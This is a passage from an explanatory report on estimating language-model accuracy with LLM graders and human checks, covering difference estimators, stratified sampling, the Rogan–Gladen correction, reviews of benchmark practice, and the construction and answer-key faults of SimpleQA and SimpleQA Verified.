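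Suppose the grader reports low confidence on a fifth of March's answers. Of those, it wrongly passes 35% and wrongly fails 5%. On the other four fifths, it disagrees with reviewers 2.5% of the time. The overall disagreement rates are the same as before. Neyman's rule assigns about 94 of the 200 checks to the low-confidence fifth, and the margin falls from ±4.3 to ±3.3 points, a precision that would take about 340 checks without strata.

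The auditor does not know the standard deviation of the gap before checking begins, so the library of Martinon and colleagues uses the standard deviation of the grader's own scores instead. Taken literally, this rule is risky for a pass-or-fail grader. If the grader passes every answer in a stratum, its scores there do not vary, so the stratum receives no checks even though it may contain convincing errors. A minimum number of checks per stratum prevents this. The library can also estimate a separate weight λ for each stratum, which helps if the grader is reliable on arithmetic but not on clinical guidelines.

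Active sampling gives each answer its own probability of being checked by a human, in proportion to the grader's uncertainty about it. The auditor then weights each gap between the human and grader scores by the inverse of that probability. If reviewers find an error in an answer that the grader passed with near-certainty, that error gets a very large weight, so sensible designs set a minimum probability.

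### When the checks come from another population

The difference estimator, tuned or not, needs human checks of items drawn at random from the target population with known inclusion probabilities. The Rogan–Gladen correction can use checks of items from elsewhere, but only if the grader's error rates are the same there as in the target population. Both methods assume the reviewers' verdicts are correct, so the reviewers' errors remain in the corrected figure.

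The next table shows the effect of auditing March's answers with checks from somewhere else. The true accuracy is 83.3%, and each entry is the average that a method would approach with unlimited checks.

| Source of the checks | Human verdicts alone | Difference estimator | Tuned | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of March's answers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Harder questions (60% correct), same grader error rates | 60.0% | 71.2% | 67.7% | 83.3% |
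| Equally accurate answers, but with more obvious errors (grader passes 30% of wrong ones) | 83.3% | 86.7% | 86.1% | 88.2% |

Harder questions produce more wrong answers, so the grader passes more wrong answers in total. Its average gap grows from 7 to 19 points, and the difference estimator subtracts too much. The tuned version does worse because it relies more heavily on the human results from the wrong population. Rogan and Gladen's formula is unaffected, so Lee and colleagues prefer it for teams that check a fixed set of answers once and then grade new batches, each with its own accuracy. In the original paper on prediction-powered inference, Angelopoulos and colleagues also include a version for shifts of this kind. It inverts the grader's confusion matrix, which for two labels is the same correction as Rogan and Gladen's. They used it to count plankton in images from 2014 with labels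 from 2013.

The last row is probably closer to what happens when an auditor borrows checks from a benchmark. Errors on harder questions tend to be harder to spot, so the share of wrong answers that a grader passes probably changes with accuracy. When it does, Rogan and Gladen's formula gives the largest error of the four methods, because it divides the mistake by s − a. Confidence intervals do not account for any of these biases, and extra checks from the same source do not reduce them.

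The grader can also change. Mozer warns that providers often update their models without notice. If one version grades the checked answers and a later version grades the rest of the log, the gap measured on the checked answers may not apply to the rest. The auditor can avoid this by grading the whole log in one run with a fixed version and drawing the sample from that log.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also objects that corrections like Rogan and Gladen's usually estimate the error rates first and then adjust a finished result. It proposes a constrained maximum-likelihood method instead. Chen and colleagues show that ordinary maximum likelihood already matches the tuned difference estimator when the checks are random and the sample is large, so any gain from constraints would have to come from small samples or from sound outside knowledge of how bad the grader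 can be.

Comparing two models with one shared set of human checks is another way of using the wrong population. Suppose an old and a new model are both 83.3% accurate, but the new one writes more persuasively, so the grader passes 60% of its wrong answers and 50% of the old model's. Overall, the grader passes 91.7% of the new model's answers and 90.0% of the old model's. If the auditor pools the checks and subtracts the average gap between grader and human scores from both pass rates, the new model still appears more accurate by 1.7 percentage points. Mozer derives this result for randomised trials and shows that the bias does not depend on the number of checks.

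When the grader's error rates are measured only on the old model, Rogan and Gladen's formula gives an estimate of 86.8% for the new model and 83.3% for the old one, doubling the false lead to 3.5 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this amplification as a risk whenever models share one set of grader error rates. The amplification is most severe when s − a is small. Separate random checks for each model remove the bias, but with 200 checks per model, the difference estimator's margin of error for the gap between the models is about ±6.3 points.

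## Experiments in which the true accuracy is known

The formulas in the earlier sections rely on approximations that can fail when there are few checks. Researchers can test an audit method directly on a set of outputs whose labels they already have. They hide the labels, draw a sample, reveal only the labels of the sampled outputs, and compare the estimate with the accuracy of the full set. They repeat this hundreds or thousands of times with new samples.

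The repetitions show how far the average estimate is from the truth (the bias) and how often the confidence intervals contain the truth (the coverage). They also give the typical error, which is the square root of the average squared error and reflects both bias and random scatter. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of checks, so a method that cuts it by 5% needs about 5% fewer checks to reach the same error.

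These experiments leave out some of the hardest parts of a real audit. Only two of the studies below, on multiple-choice exams and on synthetic transactions, have a true answer key. The others treat human labels as the truth, so they can't detect the labelers' mistakes. The reviewers in the earlier example measured an accuracy of 93.6% when the true figure was 95%. If an experiment used their labels as the truth, a method that estimated 93.6% would appear exactly right. The population is also fixed, with no answers missing from the log, no undecided claims, and no updates to the model or the grader partway through. None of the studies below measured the factual accuracy of long answers.

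### Strata based on a model's confidence

Choi and colleagues based their simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on its answers to 8,000 questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro. They grouped the answers by stated confidence, as described earlier, and ran 5,000 audits for each sample size and allocation. With 200 checks, the results were as follows. (The figure for simple random sampling comes from the standard formula, not from their simulations.)

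| Design | Typical error (points) | Random checks with the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 4.56 | 75 |
| Simple random sampling | 2.8 | 200 |
| Proportional allocation | 2.46 | 250 |
| Ideal (Neyman) allocation | 2.41 | 260 |

Proportional strata therefore saved about a fifth of the checks, while equal allocation wasted more than half of them. GPT-5.5 reported similar confidence on most questions, so an equal split put many checks in small groups and too few in the group that contained most of the answers. Equal allocation did well in the earlier example because half of the flagged answers were wrong and almost none of the others were, whereas GPT-5.5's confidence separated right from wrong answers much less sharply.

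The ideal allocation barely improved on proportional allocation, even though it used the true error rates. The pattern was the same on MMMU-Pro, an exam with images, although the estimates varied more with small samples. Choi and colleagues used only the first 1,000 questions in the MMMU-Pro file, so those results apply only to those questions.

The experiments also tested a mathematical guarantee that holds however the errors are distributed. The results never violated it, but it is very loose. For 200 proportional checks, it ensures only that at most 74% of audits will miss the true accuracy by five points or more. Judging by the typical error, the real share is about 4%.

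### When a grader saves human work

Choi and colleagues also worked out when an automatic grader reduces the number of human checks. They assumed that the auditor uses the Rogan–Gladen correction and needs human checks only to estimate the grader's error rates. Their label-efficiency ratio is

t(1 − t)(s − a)² / [ t√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − t)√(a(1 − a)) ]²

Here t is again the true accuracy, s is the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and a is the share of wrong answers that it passes. The ratio is the number of human checks a simple random audit needs, divided by the number the correction needs for the same precision. The grader saves human checks only if the ratio is above 1. For the March grader described earlier, with t at 83.3%, s at 98% and a at 50%, the ratio is 0.80, so the correction needs 25% more checks than a simple random audit.

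Eight models graded one another's answers, giving 56 pairs of model and grader. Only six pairs had a ratio above 1 on MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro. The highest ratio was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 grading the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5, 84% of its verdicts were right, but a grader that passed every answer would have been right about 81% of the time. The ratio for this pair was only 0.25, so the correction would need four times as many checks as a random audit.

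The condition favours the grader because it treats automatic grading as free and unlimited and leaves out the cost of finding enough wrong answers to estimate a. At October 2026 prices, the six successful pairs would save money only if a human check cost more than a break-even amount, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 depending on the pair.

However, the condition also assumes an inefficient way of using the grader. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 passed 84.4% of correct answers and 40.2% of wrong ones, and 70% of its verdicts were right. These figures imply a label-efficiency ratio of about 0.25. With the tuned difference estimator and random checks, 100 human checks combined with the same grader would be about as informative as 124 human checks alone. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on the Rogan–Gladen correction to save checks, but not against using graders.

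### Strata and corrections use the same information

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured how much strata, corrections and unequal allocation each contribute. Three of their datasets record which of two AI responses people preferred. The fourth, which is the closest to factual accuracy, covers 19 question-answering systems that answered the same 1,000 questions, with human labels for whether the cited evidence supports each answer. In the main comparisons, the researchers revealed a quarter of the labels, or 250 for each question-answering system.

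They first sorted the items into ten strata by automatic score and sampled proportionally. Compared with sampling without these strata, this cut squared error by 7% to 38% on the preference data and by more than half for at least ten of the 19 systems. The gain disappeared when they shuffled the scores, so it came from the information in the scores, not from stratifying alone.

A linear correction to the human results added little once the sample was stratified by score. Even the best fixed weights, calculated from the hidden labels, reduced squared error by only a further 1.00% to 5.27%. Without score strata, a similar correction had cut squared error on the preference data by 5% to 38%, about as much as the strata did. The two methods are largely substitutes, which fits the earlier result that they are identical for a pass-or-fail grader. When Liu and colleagues used the sampled labels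 to estimate a separate weight for each of the ten strata, squared error on the preference data was 3% to 9% higher than with no correction.

They recommend starting with five to ten score strata, proportional allocation and a weighted average of the human results. Smaller samples may need fewer strata. One dataset was already divided into four task groups, so using ten score bands in each group made 40 strata. With 100 checks, 30 of these strata received only two checks each. Using five bands per group gave a smaller error.

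Martinon and colleagues report a larger gain from correction in a case study of GLIDE, their software library. They used 568 conversations between users and AI agents that experts had labelled as safe or risky, so the study measured safety rather than factual accuracy. The experts considered 52.5% risky, while the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged 65.5%. With 100 human labels, the tuned difference estimator was as precise as a simple random sample of about 143 labels. A version stratified by application area was as precise as a simple random sample of about 157.

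The two studies differ mostly in their baselines. Martinon and colleagues compared the correction with a plain random sample, while Liu and colleagues compared it with a sample already stratified by score. Because the GLIDE grader gave only two verdicts, reweighting the checked conversations by verdict should achieve nearly the same gain.

*Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* worked in the opposite order, starting with a correction and then adding strata. It used two collections of student essays, one of 5,294 and one of 25,996, all scored by humans. The researchers revealed 30% of the human scores and used ChatGPT's scores for the rest. Compared with the same correction on an unstratified sample, stratifying by ChatGPT's scores reduced the variance by about 22% in the smaller collection, and stratifying by both ChatGPT's scores and essay length reduced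 it by about 21% in the larger one.

The strata helped because ChatGPT's errors varied with the score it gave. In the smaller collection, it overrated its lowest-scored essays by about 0.4 points and its highest-scored essays by more than 1.5. Without strata, the correction depends on how many high-scoring essays happen to be in the sample. A tuned weight would probably have removed some of that variation too, since the overrating grew steadily with the score. In both collections, the ideal allocation gave only a small further improvement, even though the researchers calculated it from the true variances.

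### Unequal allocation and pilot samples

The exam and essay studies suggest that unequal allocation is hardly worth the effort. Liu and colleagues, who gave more checks to strata where the automatic scores implied uncertain outcomes, found much larger effects in both directions. Squared error fell for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, by up to 49.5%, but rose by 71.7% for one of the others.

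For the system with the largest gain, the human labels did not vary within the five lowest-scoring strata, so moving checks elsewhere did no harm. For the system with the largest loss, nearly all the scores in the top stratum were close to 1, and the rule cut the checks there from 25 to five, but the evidence supported only 77% of the answers. The grader was overconfident, and the rule reduced checking where it was most needed. Making the grader's probabilities less extreme before setting the allocation lowered squared error in 20 of 27 cases, while making them more extreme raised it in 26.

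A pilot sample can reveal such errors, but it uses part of the budget. Liu and colleagues used 50 of the 250 checks for a pilot and compared several ways to allocate the other 200. In the table, the reference allocation uses only the automatic scores, and every method averages all the checks within each stratum.

| Allocation after the pilot | Systems with lower squared error than the reference | Coverage of 95% intervals |
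|---|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone (reference) | – | 94–95% |
| Pilot results alone | 0 of 19 | 75–91% |
| Half pilot, half proportional | 8 of 19 | 92–94% |
| Half pilot, half automatic scores | 17 of 19 | 88–94% |

Adaptive allocation therefore helped most systems only when it blended the pilot results with the automatic scores. This blend reduced squared error by a median of 7%, but on the preference data it beat the reference in only one of eight comparisons.

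The low coverage has two causes. The first is bias from averaging the pilot and later checks together. If a stratum's pilot results happen to look uniform, the rule assigns few further checks, and the pilot makes up most of that stratum's average. If they look mixed, the rule assigns many more checks, and the pilot counts for less. When the allocation depended on the pilot alone, this biased the estimates by up to 1.8 points.

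Choi and colleagues describe an unbiased alternative, which Liu and colleagues also tested. The auditor counts the pilot answers as known and uses only the later checks to estimate the rest of the stratum. The estimate is less precise because the pilot checks aren't used to estimate the other answers. With proportional allocation, squared error was about 19% higher than with a simple average of all the checks.

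The second cause is that the intervals are often too narrow. Liu and colleagues tested another unbiased method, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% to 93% of the time. The estimated variance was right on average, but its median was only 55% to 75% of the true variance, because a few very high estimates offset many low ones. When the researchers used the true variance instead, coverage rose to between 94% and 95%.

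This can also happen without a pilot. With 100 checks allocated by automatic scores, coverage for the system with the overconfident grader was 86%. Martinon and colleagues found coverage close to the nominal level with the same number of checks, but their task was easier because about half of the conversations were risky, so almost any sample contained plenty of both kinds.

Some methods choose individual answers to check instead of dividing the checks among strata. Liu and colleagues tested one that uses a pilot to find the answers where the grader is least reliable. It had a lower squared error than a version with uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat simple proportional stratification for only four. It controls only the expected number of checks and went over budget in about 48% of runs. In the GLIDE study, sampling uncertain conversations more heavily made 100 labels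 worth about 148, slightly less than stratifying by application area.

### Rare cases with known labels

Oversampling helped much more clearly in *AMLworld-Compact*, which concerns rare illicit transactions. Its two synthetic test sets contain 1.02 million and 1.38 million transactions, of which 0.12% and 0.05% are illicit. Because running a language model on all of them is expensive, the researchers kept every illicit transaction and sampled twice as many legitimate ones, drawing more heavily from those that simpler classifiers found suspicious. The subsets are 271 and 611 times smaller than the originals.

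The weights are essential here. A classifier that flags every transaction has an F1 score of 50% on the smaller version of the first test set if each case counts equally. Its F1 score on the full set is 0.25%, and weighting the cases in the smaller version gives the same figure.

To test the design, the researchers used one type of decision-tree classifier to choose the strata and estimated the F1 score of another type, whose results on the full set they knew. Over 500 draws per configuration, the typical error was 0.00 to 2.58 points, compared with 4.44 to 7.41 points when they sampled legitimate transactions uniformly. The error was smallest when the second classifier's false alarms were all among the transactions that the first had rated as suspicious. The design kept all of these transactions, so the estimate was the same in every draw.

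The 95% intervals were too wide, the opposite fault to those of Liu and colleagues. They contained the truth at least 99.6% of the time but were 27 to 55 points wide, so a user could not tell from an interval how accurate the estimate was. The comparison with known truth covers only the decision-tree classifiers, because the researchers did not run the language models on the full test sets.

The design also requires every transaction to be labelled in advance. It can make a labelled benchmark less work to rerun on new models, but an auditor of new outputs does not know which ones are wrong, so cannot make sure the sample includes them all. The auditor can only oversample outputs that a grader flags as suspicious, and errors the grader misses will still carry large weights.

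### Choosing the best system

A method that estimates each system's accuracy more precisely can still be worse at identifying the best system. Liu and colleagues tested this on the 19 question-answering systems. With 250 checks per system, allocating checks by the automatic scores reduced squared error for 13 of them, but it identified the best system in 97.2% of runs, compared with 99.1% for proportional allocation. With 100 checks per system, it identified the best system in 85.8% of runs, compared with 89.9% for proportional allocation.

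There are two reasons for this. First, picking a winner depends mainly on the few systems near the top, and for comparisons among them the new allocation mostly increased the variance of the individual estimates. Second, a ranking depends on the differences between estimates. If reviewers check the same questions for two systems, an unusually hard set lowers both estimates, and this effect partly cancels out in the difference. Changing the allocation separately for each system can reduce the overlap in questions, so that less of the effect cancels out.

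The best method also depends on what the ranking is for. The blend of pilot results and automatic scores put 6.0% of system pairs in the wrong order, compared with 6.7% for proportional allocation. It identified the best system slightly more often (in 99.4% of runs) but was slightly worse at finding the top three. A company choosing one model and a publisher maintaining a leaderboard could reasonably use different designs.

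### Test samples that are not random

The experiments so far draw random samples, but Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, tested what happens when the sample is not random. They used five European regions where farmers' subsidy declarations give the crop on every declared parcel of land. They imitated six ways field teams collect labels, such as staying near roads, avoiding steep or high ground, and skipping small parcels. In each run, they trained a crop classifier on 1,000 parcels chosen in one of these ways and tested it on held-out parcels from the same collection. They measured accuracy by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two crop classes, which ranges from 0 to 1.

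When the parcels were a random sample, the average score was within 0.01 of the classifier's performance across the region. When the collection favoured large parcels, the score was too high by up to 0.20. The error varied greatly between regions. No collection method inflated the score by more than about 0.03 in the German region, and sampling near roads caused almost no inflation in any region. A biased sample distorts the score only if the classifier performs differently on the parcels the sample leaves out, and this cannot be checked from the sample alone. The researchers chose regions where they expected large gaps, so 0.20 is towards the upper end of the error these practices would cause.

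*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a similar effect for an AI rater, though the truth was not known. In one test condition, 67% of the rater's positive labels were right in a set of 81 hard cases, compared with 96% (23 of 24) in a representative audit. The samples are small, but the two figures would give very different impressions of the rater.

Zaytar and colleagues tried two ways to repair the biased scores. The first was to test the classifier on parcels from different 5-kilometre blocks than those it was trained on. This barely reduced the largest gaps, because all the blocks came from the same biased collection. The second was to give more weight to labelled parcels that resembled under-represented parts of the region in satellite data, and then apply a weighted version of the difference estimator. For the worst collection method in each region, the largest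 average error was 0.07 with this approach, compared with 0.18 with separate blocks. Weighting the labels without the difference estimator worked nearly as well.

Reweighting cut the average bias from 0.053 to 0.016 across all regions and collection methods, but it cut the average error in a single run only from 0.057 to 0.040. The 95% intervals contained the true value 89% of the time. With the worst collection methods, the 1,000 weighted labels gave only as much precision as 48 to 95 equally weighted ones. Weighting by the true selection probabilities, which a real field team would not know, removed more of the bias, but the error in a single run was still 0.043 because a few labels had most of the total weight.

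An auditor could similarly reweight benchmark questions or user complaints to resemble a month's traffic, but would probably face the same problem. Zaytar and colleagues show how severe the problem can be, using a roadside dataset from Kenya where the true performance is unknown. Reweighting lowered the estimated score from 0.93 to 0.61, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.82. After weighting, the dataset's 2,478 labels gave only about as much information as 20 equally weighted labels would.

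## What reviews of benchmark practice find

Most published accuracy figures for language models come from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with an answer key. Map makers' standards call for a defined population, a probability sample, correct weights, sound reference labels, error rates for each class, confidence intervals, and a record of any departures. Reviewers have checked for some of these practices and found that benchmark makers seldom follow them.

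### What the reviewers counted

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, drawn from 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced the papers to 2,189, GPT-4o mini cut these to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445.

Only 76 of the 445 papers (17.1%) used random selection for any of their questions, and 31 (7.0%) used it alone. Even these random samples may not be probability samples of a product's outputs, because benchmark makers choose the pool they draw from. More often, makers picked questions deliberately to cover a range of cases (55.2%) or took those that met a set rule (46.2%). Another 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to obtain. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but defining an ability such as reasoning does not establish which set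 of outputs a score describes. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

These percentages are approximate. Only 46 papers had a second coder, and agreement between coders was moderate (a kappa of 0.52). The researchers tested the automatic screening on just 50 papers, so it may have discarded some relevant benchmarks. They also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, although developers often cite these.

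An earlier review, *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), gives a less bleak figure for uncertainty. It scored 24 AI benchmarks on 46 criteria. Ten (42%) ran the same model several times or reported the uncertainty of their results, and the other 14 did neither. This is compatible with the other review's finding because *BetterBench* favoured widely used benchmarks and applied a looser standard, giving credit for repeated runs. Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the original results.

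Neither review's main results report how many benchmarks weight their scores to match a population or how many have faulty answer keys. Recent guidance addresses some of these issues. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written by government evaluators, recommends that testers define what they are measuring, check that a benchmark is large and hard enough, and compare automatic scores with human judgments on a representative sample. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a set of recommendations for testing models that screen research papers, comes closer to surveying practice and calls for complete confusion matrices, confidence intervals, and a stated rule for invalid outputs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sought comments on its own draft guidance until March 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for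 Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

### What the error bars cover

Intervals are missing even though methods for computing them exist. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library for comparing models and notes that every statistical routine in it is decades old.

When developers do report intervals, they sometimes make them too narrow by treating related questions as independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without a correction for clustering. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction added only 10%, so testers have to calculate it for each benchmark.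 *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% smaller than they should be.

It must also be clear what an interval is estimating. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises guidance from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark. All of them have been asked, so the only uncertainty comes from the model's answers varying between runs. Generalized accuracy is the model's performance across a larger universe of similar questions. Its interval is wider because it must also account for the choice of questions. NIST illustrates its methods with 22 models on three benchmarks, and notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy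 but not in generalized accuracy.

Neither figure measures a product's accuracy. Benchmark accuracy covers only a small set of questions, all of which the tester has checked. Generalized accuracy treats those questions as a random sample from a larger universe, although nobody drew them that way. Miller states this assumption and calls the universe hypothetical, infinite and unseen. An interval based on this assumption may be right for questions like those in the benchmark and still be far from the product's accuracy when it answers real users.

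NIST's statistical model also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated runs of the same question. The tested AI models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and one about the validity of logical arguments. Compared with the logic task, results on the table task varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. Repeated runs would therefore help more with the logic task, and extra questions would help more with the table task.

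### SimpleQA's questions and answer key

SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, shows how much the choice of questions can affect a score. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe how it was built in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Human trainers wrote questions with a single answer that would not change over time. They looked at four answers to each question from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one answer was wrong. A second trainer then answered it independently, and the question stayed only if the two trainers agreed. After further checks, 4,326 questions remained.

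These questions are not a sample of what people ask. The trainers chose the subjects, and a question could not be included if all four model answers were right. Suppose users ask 10,000 factual questions, and a model correctly answers all 9,000 easy ones and half of the 1,000 hard ones. Its accuracy is 95%, but it would score 50% on a benchmark of only the hard ones. Weighting can't recover the 95%, because the benchmark contains no easy questions to weight.

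Questions drawn from real use no longer represent that use if a benchmark's makers then filter them for difficulty. For one part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a group of factuality benchmarks, researchers collected questions that reflected the interests of many users, then kept only those that were still challenging for models. They could still have represented the original questions by also keeping a random sample of the rejected ones and recording how many they had rejected. The easy and hard questions would then be two strata with known weights.

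Wei and colleagues checked the answer key by having a third trainer answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. An automatic grader marked 56 of the answers as wrong. The researchers examined all 56 and traced 28 to faults in the data, such as ambiguous questions or reputable sources that disagreed. They estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. The 95% confidence interval for 28 in 1,000 is about 1.9% to 4.0%. The true rate could be higher, because they did not examine the 944 answers that matched the key. Some of those could also be faulty if all three trainers relied on the same mistaken page, and about 3,500 of the questions have Wikipedia as a source.

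Selecting harder questions also raises the share of wrong answers in the answer key. Suppose 3% of the answers in a key are wrong, and a model gets 90% of the other questions right. If the model is marked wrong on every question with a wrong key, it fails 12.7% of the questions. A harder benchmark built only from those failures would have a key that was wrong about 24% of the time.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts the SimpleQA benchmark to 1,000 questions. The original had 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. The researchers removed near-duplicates, questions that shared a source page, and questions whose source websites restricted AI companies' use of their content. They also balanced the topics and answer types. When choosing between questions, they favoured those that three leading models had all got wrong.

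They then removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions (12%) because they were ambiguous or sources disagreed about the answer. That is four times the fault rate Wei and colleagues had estimated. The two teams used different criteria, but favoring difficult questions earlier probably also raised the share of faulty ones.

Haas and colleagues report one model's score after each step. The F-score below is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

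| Stage | Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Duplicates removed, topics and answer types balanced | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Ambiguous and disputed questions removed | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Ranges accepted for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Questions that leading models all got right removed | 1,000 | 55.6% |

Accepting a range of numbers raised the score by 1.9 points without changing any questions. Dropping 73 easy questions then lowered it by 2.8 points. The final score is close to the original only because the changes offset each other.

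They did not offset each other for every model. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new version than on the old one. It was also one of the three models whose failures were used to decide which questions to keep, which probably explains part of the drop. A benchmark built from one model's mistakes can be unfair to that model. Because of this risk, Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude models on the original SimpleQA and found that it was hard for them too.

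In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led on SimpleQA Verified with 55.6%, followed by GPT-5 with 52.3% and o3 with 51.9%. Newer models have since replaced all three. These models were tested without web search or other tools, and Haas and colleagues report near-perfect results with tools. The benchmark therefore measures what a model can recall and is of little use for judging a product that looks things up. Auditors have nevertheless applied SimpleQA to Google's AI Overviews, as the next section describes.

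SimpleQA does not meet the map makers' requirements for a defined population of outputs and a probability sample from it, but it does better on documentation. Both teams explain how they selected the questions. Wei and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to long answers.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

SimpleQA graders mark each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "not attempted" category matters because two models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they mislead people. The table shows two comparisons, one published by OpenAI and one from the results of Haas and colleagues.

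| Model | Test | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | SimpleQA Verified | 19% | 16% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | SimpleQA Verified | 51% | 44% | 5% |

o4-mini scored slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI argues that scoreboards based only on accuracy encourage guessing, because a guess might earn a point while admitting ignorance never does.

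Wei and colleagues describe a score that subtracts a penalty for each wrong answer:

score = share correct − p × share wrong

Here p is the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the credit for a correct one. With p at zero, the score is ordinary accuracy. For the two OpenAI models in the first comparison, o4-mini stays ahead only if p is below about 0.04, so almost any penalty reverses the order. In the second comparison, GPT-5 answered far more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4, and it stays ahead until p reaches about 1.2. GPT-5 would be the better choice when a wrong answer does little harm, as in a pub quiz, and Claude Opus 4 might be better when a wrong answer could do serious harm, as with questions about drug doses.

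The F-score is a weaker safeguard against guessing. If C is the share of all questions answered correctly and A is the share attempted, the F-score equals 2C/(1 + A). A model can therefore raise its F-score by answering any question it has more than half that score's chance of getting right. For example, a model with an F-score of 40% would gain from guesses that were wrong almost 80% of the time. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing, and say that a penalty for wrong answers solves the problem if users can agree on its size.

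### The map makers' own record

Olofsson cites a review of every article on mapping land change in two major remote sensing journals between 2005 and 2010. All but a few of the articles omitted the bias and uncertainty of their area figures, even though Card had published the necessary equations in 1982. Based on a quick look at recent papers, Olofsson thinks practice has probably improved since the review, but notes that nobody has formally checked.

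Machine learning has also brought in new map makers, whose sampling and validation practices differ. In *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML*, Rolf (2023) reports that probability samples are far from standard in geospatial machine learning and that researchers often assemble datasets from whatever is available. Sialelli and colleagues similarly describe a proliferation of maps released without adequate validation.

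Test sets assembled in this way can easily overrepresent a class that is simple to identify, which inflates measured accuracy. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of forest cases and 60% of cropland cases. Its accuracy is 91.5% on a test set that is 90% forest, but would be 77.5% in a region that is half forest and half cropland. Weighting each class by its share of the region would correct the figure only if the test cases within each class were a random sample.

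Rolf also describes a dispute among map makers about the common practice of testing models at locations well away from the training locations. Some consider this essential because neighbouring places resemble each other, so testing nearby makes a model look better than it is. Others object that such tests have no theoretical basis as measures of a map's accuracy. Rolf answers that both sides can be right, because distant test locations help show how a model would do in a new region, while a probability sample shows how accurate a finished map is.

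### What benchmarks do well

The same distinction supports a defence of benchmarks. Their makers often want to rank models or find weaknesses, and a random sample of ordinary traffic can be poorly suited to those purposes.

One advantage of a benchmark is that every model answers the same questions. As in the ranking experiments described earlier, this usually makes the difference between two scores more precise. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

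√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the two models' standard errors and r is the correlation between their scores on the individual questions. On SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55.3% of the 1,000 questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 50.9%. If they had answered separate sets of questions, the difference would be 4.4 points with a margin of ±4.4, so it would barely stand out from chance. With a correlation of 0.5, which Miller uses in an example, the margin falls to ±3.1. Without the shared questions, that precision would take twice as many questions per model.

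A reader who compares the two models' separate intervals would miss this gain. Each interval extends about 3.1 points either way, so they overlap, even though the paired comparison shows a clear difference. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports how many neighbouring models in its ranking have non-overlapping intervals. Reporting intervals improves on most leaderboards, but checking for overlap will leave some real differences classed as uncertain. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) recommends basing ranks on statistical tests and giving each rank a confidence interval.

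Hard questions also make differences between models easier to detect. Older factual tests such as TriviaQA no longer separate the best models, which all do well on them. Suppose two models both answer the easiest 90% of users' questions correctly, and get 60% and 50% of the rest right. Their overall accuracies are then 96% and 95%. If each model is tested on 1,000 of users' questions chosen at random, the one-point difference has a margin of ±1.8 points, so it could easily be chance. If each is tested on 1,000 of the hard questions instead, the difference is ten points, with a margin of ±4.3.

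That comparison is reliable only if the easy questions are equally easy for both models. If the model that was better on hard questions got 2% of the easy ones wrong, its overall accuracy would be 94.2%, and the other model would be the better choice for ordinary users. A benchmark with only hard questions would not show this.

A benchmark score is good evidence about which model does better on questions like those in the benchmark, and about whether a new version has improved on them. Developers can also use the wrong answers to find what to fix. None of these uses requires a probability sample of real traffic, but a claim about how often a product's users receive correct answers does. A company could reasonably use a hard benchmark to choose between two models, then draw a random sample from its usage log after release to estimate how accurate the chosen one is.

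## Accuracy audits of systems in public use

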